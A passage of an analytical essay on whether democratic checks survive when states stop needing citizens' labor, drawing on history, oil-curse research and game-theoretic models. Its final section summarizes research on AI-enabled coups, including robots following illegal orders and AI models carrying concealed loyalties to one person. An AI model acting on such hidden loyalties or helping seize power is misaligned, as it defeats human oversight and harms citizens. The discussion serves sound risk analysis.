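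The southern economy's dependence on Black men's labor did not protect their right to vote. They gained that right under the Constitution in 1870, and Ticchi and Vindigni count Black men's service in the Civil War among the reasons. From 1890 onward, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to drive them from the polls, even though planters still needed their labor to grow cotton. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

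Machines then ended much of that dependence. They picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (Alston and Ferrie, 1999) argues that planters had kept workers loyal with protection and small favors, so southern politicians blocked federal welfare programs that would have made those favors unnecessary. The politicians' opposition weakened once machines replaced the workers. Black southerners won the vote through mass protest and federal enforcement of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years. The vote may have been easier to win because planters no longer needed to keep workers powerless to hold wages down.

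Advanced AI could likewise remove a source of workers' leverage and, with it, a reason to repress them. A government that needed no bus drivers would have no reason to ban their strikes. But partial automation could increase coercion for a while. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, AI that did most jobs would make a worker's effort less valuable, which discourages force, but would also leave the worker with fewer alternatives, which makes force easier to use. The few people whose work remained essential, such as technicians who kept the weapons running, might face the tightest control.

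People whose labor nobody needs can also have resources that others want. In the 1830s white settlers in Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land, not their labor. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the US Army expelled most of the Cherokees in 1838, and thousands died. A state that ran on AI would want land and electricity for its data centers, and its citizens would be using both.

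### What happened when states stopped needing some of their citizens

Even if soldiers and strikers won the vote, something else may sustain it now. Von Knebel separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they have lasted, and most of the evidence so far concerns why they arose. If the vote still depended on people's usefulness to the state, those who stopped being useful should have begun to lose it.

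The end of conscription is a good test of whether the vote still depends on military service, because governments gave up a power over nearly every young man at a known date. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that men old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after it stopped conscripting. France, Spain and Italy ended conscription in the 2000s and Germany suspended it in 2011, and none of them took the vote away from young men.

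Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has held competitive elections since 1953. Its government has needed no soldiers in that time, but it has also had no army that could overthrow it. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a state that keeps its weapons and automates them.

The vote is only one democratic check, and the others can weaken while everyone still votes. Hungary ended conscription in 2004, and its courts and press lost much of their independence after 2010. Turkey's checks weakened in the same period, although it still drafted young men. Finland and Norway kept the draft and remained stable democracies. Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that conscription protects democracies from coups.

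Any effect of ending the draft on democracy could be slow to appear. The V-Dem Institute counted the United States among the countries becoming less democratic in 2025, 52 years after its draft ended. But so much else changed in those years that nobody can attribute the decline to the end of the draft.

Retired people have become less useful to the state than young men who escape the draft. Most have left work for good, armies don't recruit them, and governments spend a great deal on their pensions and medical care. Yet about three quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. In 2005 President Bush proposed letting younger workers put part of their payroll taxes into private accounts. He promised not to change benefits for people over 55, but many of them opposed the plan anyway, and Congress never voted on it.

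The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the federal pension program, helped make older Americans politically active by giving them an income, free time and a benefit worth defending. They became more influential after the government began supporting them than they had been when more of them worked. This is evidence against the view, held by Holmes and by Kulveit and colleagues, that living on state payments must leave people politically weak. But older Americans' power works through elections, so a government that no longer feared losing an election would have little reason to fear them.

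The decline of American unions offers a different kind of test, because workers still work but have lost much of their ability to strike. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 470 strikes involving at least 1,000 workers in 1952, 5 in 2009 and 31 in 2024. Working people did not lose the right to vote during this period, and many Black Americans in the South gained it.

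Workers may have lost some of their influence over elections. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson 2018) compared neighboring counties across state borders where only one state had passed a law that weakened unions. Under those laws, turnout fell by 2 to 3 percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points. Unions had helped get people to the polls, so a loss of leverage at work can reduce what people get from democracy without any government restricting their rights.

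A defender of the second premise can reply that in each of these cases a public the state still depended on protected the people it no longer needed, and that advanced AI could leave no such public. When the United States stopped needing draftees, it still needed their taxes and work, as well as volunteers to fill its army. Pensioners still have the support of workers who expect to retire. Union members kept their vote along with everyone else, and their employers still needed their work.

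The reply is plausible, and no past case can refute it, since every modern democracy has needed most of its people. But it changes the second premise considerably, because usefulness no longer protects each person or group separately. The vote therefore need not shrink in step with automation. If a state replaced half its workers, the other half might still defend everyone's rights. How long that lasted would depend on whether those who remained useful saw the others as people like themselves. White southerners did not see their Black neighbors that way in 1900, and the federal government, which could have enforced the Constitution, let Black disenfranchisement stand for more than sixty years.

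Courts have also protected the voting rights of people with almost no leverage. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that barred more than 80,000 people from voting because they had a court-appointed guardian for all their affairs, and parliament changed the law that year. Most had severe disabilities. They had never threatened a revolution, and few could have gone on strike or served in an army.

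## What oil wealth has done to autocracies and to democracies

A government funded mainly by oil needs less from most of its people than other modern governments do. Oil states are therefore the closest real-world test of the third premise, that established democracies would lose their checks if they stopped depending on their citizens. Most research on these states is about whether oil money keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. There is less research on whether oil has brought down existing democracies, which matters more for the leading state.

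### Why oil might help a dictator

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross published the first statistical comparison of oil wealth and political systems across many countries. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, and he suggested three mechanisms:

- Oil lets a government keep taxes low and hand out jobs, subsidies and contracts, so people have less to complain about and more to lose by complaining.
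- It pays for police and soldiers who can deal with anyone who complains anyway.
- It makes a country rich without changing how most people live. Industrial growth usually moves people into cities, keeps them in school longer and gives them specialized jobs, and such people are harder to rule by decree.

An established democracy has already gone through the social changes that oil wealth can let a country skip, so patronage and repression could threaten it soonest.

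Ross compared countries that may differ for reasons other than oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so oil may not explain why it differs from Sweden today. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself. Using data going back to 1800, they asked whether a country such as Venezuela became less democratic when its oil income rose. Venezuela's colonial past was the same before and after the rise, so it cannot explain any change between the two periods.

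Haber and Menaldo did not find that oil and mineral wealth makes countries less democratic. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries they looked at closely, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo's close look at the 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster. A study that looked only at oil countries could miss that they might have democratized sooner without oil.

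Andersen and Ross also objected to treating two centuries as one period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

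The chance that a country would become democratic in a given year changed at about the same time:

| Period | Oil income under $100 per person | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with less than $500 of oil per person had about a 54% chance of becoming democratic at some point in those 22 years, compared with about 15% for a major producer.

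Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. If it did, rents hurt democracy mainly when the government controls them. AI income would then be most like oil income if the state taxed AI companies heavily or took them over.

Their estimates are modest when they analyze all countries together. If they date the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they date it to 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. They think both figures understate oil's effect on dictatorships, because the average also includes democracies, where other studies had found little effect.

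Missing data explain part of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish less about themselves, and researchers usually drop any country and year with a missing figure. Lall reports in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that Haber and Menaldo's main analysis left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become democratic. He filled the gaps with many sets of plausible values, estimated from the available data, and combined the results. The benefit that Haber and Menaldo had attributed to oil disappeared, but the harm after 1980 remained. The same method also eliminated much of the effect found in Ross's 2001 analysis, which had left out many autocracies with little oil.

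Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent still disagree in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (2016). They followed 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, allowed oil to have a different effect in each country, and found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy, even after 1980. But their method cannot use a country whose score never changes, so for one measure they had to drop nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil keeps dictatorships from changing, these are some of the countries where its effect should be strongest.

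In a 2014 meta-analysis of 29 studies, Anar Ahmadov found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall. The negative effect was larger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America oil was associated with more democracy. Most of the evidence is consistent with a small negative effect on average, which has been stronger since about 1980 and varies widely between regions.

### How oil keeps autocracies in place

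A dictatorship can give way to a democracy or to another dictatorship. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, tracked both outcomes in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, 2.2% of autocracies became democracies and 2.4% fell to a new group of autocrats. When a country's oil income rose, its rulers became less likely to lose power to rival autocrats, but the chance of democracy did not clearly change. Military spending also rose, which may have discouraged coups. In Lall's version of the analysis, which fills in missing data, rising oil income made both outcomes less likely.

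If military spending is part of the explanation, oil money protects rulers partly by buying the loyalty of an army they still need.

Governments also seem to become more democratic when oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores followed the general trend among oil producers. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 had risen relative to that trend, and after 15 years the average gain was about 9 points out of 100. The average was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 for the larger producers in that group, though there were only six of them.

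The order of events fits the idea that governments concede more when they need their people again. Government revenue began to fall a year after oil output peaked and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, and governments did not respond with more violence. But the sample also includes Albania, Hungary and Romania, where declining oil output does not explain why they became democratic when communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe. Even after their gains, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

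### Whether oil brings down democracies

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) argue in *The Political Resource Curse: An Empirical Re-Evaluation* that oil should do little harm where checks already exist. Oil money helps a ruler avoid making concessions, but in a democracy earlier rulers have already made them. Legislators and voters can watch how the government spends the new money and stop it from buying supporters.

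They tested this on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, a period with 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. Their model estimates a country's chance of being a democracy from whether it was one the year before and how much of its economy came from oil and minerals. The effect of those resources can differ between autocracies and democracies in the model.

According to their estimates, if resource income grows by 10% of GDP, an autocracy's odds of being a democracy the next year fall by about 40%, while a democracy's odds of remaining one fall by less than 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The effect on autocracies also builds over time. If resources rose permanently from 35% to 38.5% of Saudi Arabia's GDP, its chance of being a democracy ten years later would fall by more than half.

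This is the best statistical evidence against the third premise, but it has a serious gap because all the countries that Wiens and his coauthors classify as highly dependent on resources were autocracies. They therefore extrapolated their estimate for a highly dependent democracy from democracies that depended much less on resources.

Lall reanalyzed data from Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) and reached the opposite conclusion about democracies, finding that those with more oil were more likely to collapse between 1980 and 2006. His estimates imply that ten times as much oil income per person raised the odds of collapse in a given year by roughly 80%. He found no clear effect for the years 1960 to 1979. In the later period, doubling a country's average income roughly halved the odds of collapse, so a democracy that became much richer from oil might be no more fragile overall.

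Ross and Lall both suggest that oil may endanger only poor democracies, because its effect was statistically significant where average income was below $5,000 but not where it was higher. But in Lall's figures, the estimated harm is slightly larger in the richer countries. That estimate was not significant because it was three times as uncertain, and it is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a serious harm. The result is too imprecise to offer a rich leading state much reassurance.

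Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each country they studied with a weighted mix of countries that had no similar oil boom, starting after the year its oil discoveries peaked. They chose each mix to match the country's earlier history as closely as possible. India's mix was about half Japan and two-fifths Costa Rica.

Across 12 countries, democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in their twins. Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its twin reached 6. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no detectable effect. Their results are weak evidence that established democracies can withstand resource wealth, because resources made up only about 2% of India's economy before its peak and less than 7% of Colombia's, too little for either government to stop depending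 on its taxpayers.

### Why some rulers provide for their people

Oil can improve people's lives while it weakens their institutions. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950. They became richer and better educated, and fewer infants died, but their democratic institutions got worse.

Whether people benefit from oil wealth depends a great deal on what their ruler fears. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue that some oil states are generous because of the threat of revolt. They test this explanation with a case study of Oman and a statistical comparison of oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world.

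In the 1960s Oman's sultan, Said bin Taimur, spent very little on his subjects, even after oil exports began. A rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar turned into a Marxist movement that wanted to bring down all the Gulf monarchies. In 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British help and began to build schools, clinics and roads. The rebels had lost by 1976, but the spending continued, which suggests that a state can keep providing for people after the threat that prompted it has gone. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs within weeks.

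Equatorial Guinea's rulers had similar oil income per person and faced no comparable mass movement. The National once ranked the country 30th in the world by income but 136th on the Human Development Index, which also counts health and education. It reported that more than 70% of the country's people lived in poverty.

### Norway kept its taxpayers

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, but it did not begin producing oil until 1971. It could decide how to use the oil money through institutions that already worked.

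Norway puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. As a guideline, the government withdraws about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly the expected return after inflation, and parliament must approve the amount in the budget. These withdrawals cover between a fifth and a quarter of government spending. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, for a country of fewer than 6 million people, but a minister who wants to spend more of it has to persuade a majority in parliament.

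A parliamentary majority could also change the 3% guideline, so the fund relies on democratic checks and could not replace them. It does make misuse harder to hide, because a government that raided the fund would have to do so in a public budget, and voters know roughly what the fund is worth.

Norway kept its income and sales taxes after it found oil, and taxpayers still fund most government spending, so the state never stopped depending on its citizens. Its history shows that a democracy can receive enormous oil revenues without relying on them, which is a weaker finding than admirers of Norway's oil fund often suggest.

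Strong institutions may help keep other states dependent on their taxpayers too. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, studied 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments with more income from concentrated resources such as oil tended to be worse at collecting other taxes, except where legislatures or courts effectively limited the executive. Dependence on taxpayers may in turn help sustain those limits. A country whose citizens no longer earned much could not preserve this dependence as Norway has, however well it designed its fund.

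### Venezuela fell after forty years

When Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, oil was already its government's main source of income. The country then held competitive elections for forty years, while soldiers took power in Argentina, Brazil and Chile. Thad Dunning, whose work Blanco and colleagues summarize, thinks oil can make wealthy people less afraid of democracy, because the government can spend oil money on the poor without taxing the rich. This would help explain why oil was associated with more democracy in Latin America.

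The arrangement failed when the money ran short. Oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, Venezuelan living standards fell, and in 1989 soldiers killed hundreds of people during riots over price increases. Low oil income discredited the parties that had run the old democracy. Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998, when Venezuelan oil sold for around $10 a barrel.

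In December 2002, managers and staff at Venezuela's state oil company joined a general strike against Chávez and shut down most of the country's oil production. Few workers anywhere have had as much leverage over a government. But the army stayed loyal to Chávez, and the government fired about 18,000 of the strikers and restarted the wells without them.

High oil prices then helped Chávez pay for popular social programs while he weakened the institutions that could restrain him. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. In 2024 the electoral authority declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the winner of the presidential election without publishing detailed results, although tallies the opposition had collected from most polling stations showed him losing badly.

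Venezuela is the clearest case of a long-standing democracy that depended on rents and collapsed. The case is an imperfect test, because the country was poor and unequal compared with today's rich democracies, and because other Latin American countries lost their democracies without oil. Still, the timing suggests that a democracy that uses rents to pay for social peace is vulnerable when the rents fall, and that a leader who wants to dismantle its checks has more money to do so when they rise again.

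### Kuwait and Timor-Leste

Kuwait has no personal income tax, and oil supplies about 90% of its government's revenue. Yet for most of the period since 1963, the country has had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them from office, although the emir chose the prime minister. If rulers accepted such parliaments only because they needed taxes, we would not expect Kuwait to have had one.

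Kuwait's parliament has never been secure. Emirs closed it in 1976 and again in 1986. Iraq's invasion then drove the ruling family into exile and made it dependent on support from Kuwaitis and foreign allies. While in exile, the family promised opposition leaders that it would restore the constitution, and parliament returned in 1992. In May 2024 a new emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Since then the government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

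Kuwaitis had few ways to penalize the emir for this. They paid no income tax that they could withhold, and most of those with jobs worked for the state. But Kuwait was never a full democracy, because voters could not replace the ruler. Its history is therefore better evidence of how a monarch can withdraw a partial check than of what an established democracy would do.

Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 as one of the poorest countries in Asia, and petroleum soon paid for most of its budget. In 2005 it set up a fund modeled on Norway's, and parliament must approve withdrawals. Governments have often withdrawn much more than the sustainable amount, and the fund could run dry in the 2030s. But elections have stayed competitive, and governments and presidents have lost them and left office.

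Timor-Leste's people can still make politicians back down. In September 2025, after students protested in the capital, parliament dropped a plan to buy new cars for its members and agreed to end lifetime pensions for former members. Most of the protesters probably paid little tax. Timor-Leste therefore shows that a democracy can survive on oil revenue for two decades, at least in a small country where memories of the fight for independence are fresh and foreign donors are watching.

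### What oil states cannot show

Hardly any rich democracy has lived mainly on rents. Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, may come closest. Phosphate mining made its people some of the world's richest in the 1970s, and they paid no income tax, yet parliament regularly voted governments out. After the phosphate ran low, Nauru came to depend on Australian payments for holding asylum seekers. In 2014 its government forced out the chief justice, and its parliament suspended several opposition members. Because the country is so small, nobody can say how much either source of money influenced these events.

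Most oil states are also a poor guide to what would happen in the leading state, because their institutions were weak or new when the money arrived. In an old democracy, judges, officials and parties have long experience of accepting defeat peacefully, both in arguments and in elections. In this respect, the danger is probably smaller than the oil record suggests.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates the danger. Gulf governments have already replaced much of their citizens' labor with that of foreign workers, whom they can deport. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. But these governments still fill most senior posts in their ministries and security forces with citizens, and need those citizens to obey.

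Iran's oil workers and army commanders helped bring down a ruler with plenty of oil money. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and cut exports to almost nothing. In February 1979, after months of mass protest, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy collapsed the same day. If the wells and the armed forces had been automated, the shah's revenue would have kept coming in, and there would have been no commanders who could decide to stand aside.

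## Why leaders obey elections and courts, and what automated force would change

Courts have no soldiers, and voters can't remove a defeated president by themselves. Leaders usually obey both because they expect to do worse if they don't. In a *self-enforcing democracy*, every actor able to overturn the system does better by obeying its rules. Political scientists have several explanations for why obeying is the better choice. In all of them, a ruler who breaks the rules has to fear what other people will do, and automated police and armies could remove that fear.

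### Why citizens have to resist together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem. Resistance harms those who take part and fails unless enough people join, so each citizen's choice depends on what the others will do. In Weingast's game, a ruler faces two groups and loses power only if both resist him.

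Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to this game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs to the ruler, group A and group B, in that order. The last column shows a version of their game modified so that the ruler needs nobody's support.

| What the ruler does | Neither group resists | Both resist a ruler who needs one group | Both resist a ruler who needs neither |
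|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups' rights | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 | 8, 1, 8 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 | 12, 1, 1 |

A group that resists loses 1 unit whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the ruler needs the support of only one group but takes from both A and B. If A expects B to resist, A prefers to resist too, because it ends up with 7 units instead of the 2 it would have if it gave in. If A expects B to do nothing, A gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 1. The same citizens with the same grievances may therefore bring down the ruler or put up with him, depending on what they expect of one another.

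A ruler who takes from A and shares the proceeds with B is harder to stop. B gets a payoff of 9 by staying quiet and 7 by helping A, so in a single round B stays quiet and A gives in.

Weingast's solution depends on the game being repeated. Suppose B expects that if it abandons A now, A will abandon B later, and the ruler will take from both of them from then on. B gets 7 this year and 8 every year afterward if it helps A, or 9 this year and 2 every year afterward if it doesn't. B will help if it values next year's payoff at least a quarter as much as this year's. But if B expects the ruler to go on favoring it, B is always better off not helping A. Georgia's treatment of the Cherokees fits this case, since white settlers stood to gain the land and had little reason to think the government would take their own land next.

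A constitution can help citizens coordinate by defining which acts they should all resist. People may argue for years about whether a tax is oppressive, but everyone can see when a president stays in office after their last legal term. A court ruling can help citizens coordinate against a less obvious violation. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a lasting constitution lowers the stakes of politics. If the government must pay owners for any property it takes, for example, one group has less to lose and the ruler has less to give another. They note that most national constitutions last less than two decades, so these conditions are hard to meet.

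Cason and Mui had 522 people at two universities play the game. In the later rounds, rulers who faced new partners each time violated somebody's rights in 92.5% of rounds. Playing repeatedly with the same partners, for an uncertain number of rounds, lowered this only to 87.9%. One reason is that rulers could use repetition too, and tended to target a favored group that had helped the victim. When the two groups could also send each other a simple message about whether they planned to resist, violations fell to 53.2%.

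The favored group was more likely to help the victim when the ruler couldn't tell afterward who had helped. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which rulers who could read the groups' messages used them to choose their targets. AI surveillance could show a real ruler who is planning to resist and who has resisted before, and so weaken coordination while he still needs support.

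If the ruler needs nobody's support, coordination no longer matters. He gets 12 by taking from both groups, and resisting only reduces each group's payoff from 2 to 1. Citizens may still know from the constitution exactly when to resist, and may still trust one another, but they have no way to punish him. The payoff of B, the group he had favored, also falls, from 9 to 2, because he no longer has a reason to share with it. Groups that a ruler favors therefore have a selfish reason to oppose automated force, provided they act while he still needs them.

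### Why election losers wait for the next election

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, explains why the losing side in an election accepts the result. He assumes that parties have conflicting interests and each would like to rule alone. A defeated party could fight, but it would suffer losses, and it might win the next election if it waits. The winner could cancel that election, but the loser might then fight. Przeworski argues that even choosing the ruler by coin toss could keep the peace, if both sides expected to win often enough.

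In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006), a simple version of this argument shows how often each side has to win. Let *e* be a party's chance of winning an election. As in Powell's model of war, *p* is its chance of winning a fight and *d* is the fraction of the total that a fight would destroy. Both parties prefer elections if

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *e* ≤ *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*

If the parties are evenly matched and a fight would destroy 20% of the total, both accept elections as long as each wins between 40% and 60% of them. If the governing party then gains control of automated forces that give it a 95% chance of winning a fight, it prefers to fight unless it expects to win at least 76% of elections. If those forces could also seize power with only 2% of the total destroyed, the threshold rises to 93%, a level at which the party would face little electoral competition.

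Przeworski thinks vote counts matter partly as evidence of who would win a fight. If all citizens are about equally strong, the larger side would probably win, and knowing this discourages both sides from fighting. He concedes that vote counts no longer show who would win once warfare becomes professional and technical. Yet the United States has had a professional army since 1973, and losing parties have usually accepted defeat. Soldiers' willingness to obey the winner may explain this better than any estimate of who would win a fight.

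Wealth may protect elections too. When Przeworski wrote in 1999, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, where income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. Democracies with incomes below $1,000 per person lasted about eight years on average. The leading state would be far richer than any of these countries, which is a reason to expect its elections to last. But every rich democracy in his data relied on human soldiers and officials, so the data cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing them.

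Expectations can also break down without any change in weapons. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* (2023) describes a spiral that begins when one party falsely claims that an election was stolen. The other party starts to fear that its rival will rig future elections. If it expects never to win again, it has less reason to obey the rules and wait for the next election, and the first party then trusts it even less. In a recent ECPS interview (*Professor Przeworski*), however, Przeworski denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy and says people strongly value being able to choose who governs them.

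### How an election tells people when to revolt

Fearon thinks these accounts leave a puzzle. If the threat of revolt can force a ruler to hold elections, why can't it simply force him to govern well? His answer is that citizens don't know enough about how the government treats other people. If a village's school money disappears, the villagers can't tell whether the same has happened elsewhere. They could protest, but one village's protest may be too small for others to notice. A ruler can therefore cheat everyone without provoking a revolt large enough to remove him.

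An election gives citizens the information they lack. Everyone knows when the vote is due, so if a ruler cancels it, they all see this at the same time. The result also shows them how many other people are unhappy. Fearon (2011) emphasizes that the electoral calendar and known rules let citizens coordinate a revolt if a ruler suspends or blatantly rigs a vote.

Elections also prevent some unnecessary revolts. When people are poor, they may not be able to tell whether a bad harvest or a corrupt government is to blame. Without elections, they could keep the ruler honest only by sometimes revolting after what turned out to be bad luck. Elections let them vote him out instead and revolt only if he refuses to leave.

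A careful ruler can avoid sending a clear signal by disqualifying one opponent, pressuring one television station or adding a few votes in one district. Citizens might never agree on when he had gone too far. Fearon thinks election monitors can help by publicly announcing that a vote was fraudulent, and gives Ukraine's mass protests in the winter of 2004–2005 as an example.

In Fearon's models, a ruler falls if at least *k* citizens protest. Automated policing would raise *k*, since the same number of police could control a larger crowd. If *k* exceeded the number of people who would ever protest, everyone would still know that a ruler who cancelled an election had broken the rules, but their protests could not bring him down.

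Partial automation could instead give a few people great power. In Fearon's simplest model, the threat of removal can make a ruler give up a share δ of his revenue, where δ is the weight he gives to the next period. If revenue is 100 and δ is 0.9, he would give up 90 rather than break the bargain. The group that can remove him may keep all of this. If only ten technicians could shut down his machines, those ten might share the 90 while everyone else got nothing.

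### Power to obstruct without being useful

None of these theories requires citizens to pay taxes or do productive work. In Weingast's theory, groups must be able to bring down a ruler together. In Fearon's, citizens must be able to protest in large enough numbers, and in Przeworski's, the losing party must be able to do enough damage in a fight to deter one. People without jobs can still fill a square or block a doorway. This supports the view that democratic checks could outlast most paid work.

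Unarmed people can rarely defeat an army, though. A crowd usually stops a ruler because the soldiers or police he sends refuse to clear it, or because he fears they will refuse. Citizens' ability to obstruct a ruler therefore depends on whether he needs a fairly small number of other people to carry out his orders. A country might keep its checks after automating its factories and law firms if its police, soldiers and officials were still human, but it might lose them by automating only its police and army, even if everyone else still had a job.

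### Orders that people refused to carry out

In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled. But many senior officials refused to take Kapp's orders, the central bank would not pay him without an authorized signature, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

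The refusals in Berlin both harmed and helped democracy. The army's refusal to fight let Kapp take the capital, while the officials and strikers kept him from governing. The strikers' power depended on the value of their work, so general automation would have weakened them. The bank's employees, however, could obstruct Kapp as long as they controlled something he needed.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff piled furniture against the doors while some lawmakers climbed fences to get in. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag the lawmakers out, but the troops did not do it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April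 2025. It credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively.

The Korean case shows why hesitation can matter as much as open refusal. The troops could have forced their way into the chamber, but they hesitated. That gave lawmakers time to vote, and the vote gave everyone a clear reason to stop obeying Yoon. Robots following the same orders might have emptied the building before the lawmakers reached a quorum.

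Refusals often fail because a ruler can find someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the next official in line fired him. The resignations still hurt Nixon because they showed the public that something was wrong. Congress moved toward impeachment, and Nixon resigned the following August.

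### How AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Even dictators now rely on many people to fight and govern for them. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at work such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Such AI would be much more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote.

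One danger Davidson and colleagues describe is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has clearly settled which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots follow it. Davidson and colleagues do not think AI would be loyal to a leader by default, because the public, courts and officials would press for legal limits. They worry that these limits would get too little attention during a war or another emergency.

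AI systems might also have *secret loyalties*. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a new model that appeared to serve everyone but actually served him. That model could help build the next one and pass on the same loyalty. If the army bought robots controlled by such a model, it might discover their loyalty only during a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their intentions, although the deception was simple and easy to detect. Future systems might hide their loyalties better, but methods for finding them would improve too.

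A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that matched a human worker. An executive with sole access to them could use them to plan a campaign, hack other people's weapons or design new ones, without involving staff who might warn the public.

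This could happen even if a state automated only part of its army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because other units did not intervene. A few thousand robots could perhaps seize a capital while human commanders were still deciding what to do. But Kapp failed even though he held his capital, because officials and workers would not help him govern. A lasting seizure of power would probably need AI that could run offices and essential services as well as fight.

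Machines would also have less information about their surroundings. A soldier ordered to clear a "violent mob" can see that the crowd is pensioners with banners. An AI system might have only the information its commander gave it, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to be easier to fool this way than people. Better sensors could help, but only if the commander had no control over the data they sent.

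### What could still restrain such a ruler

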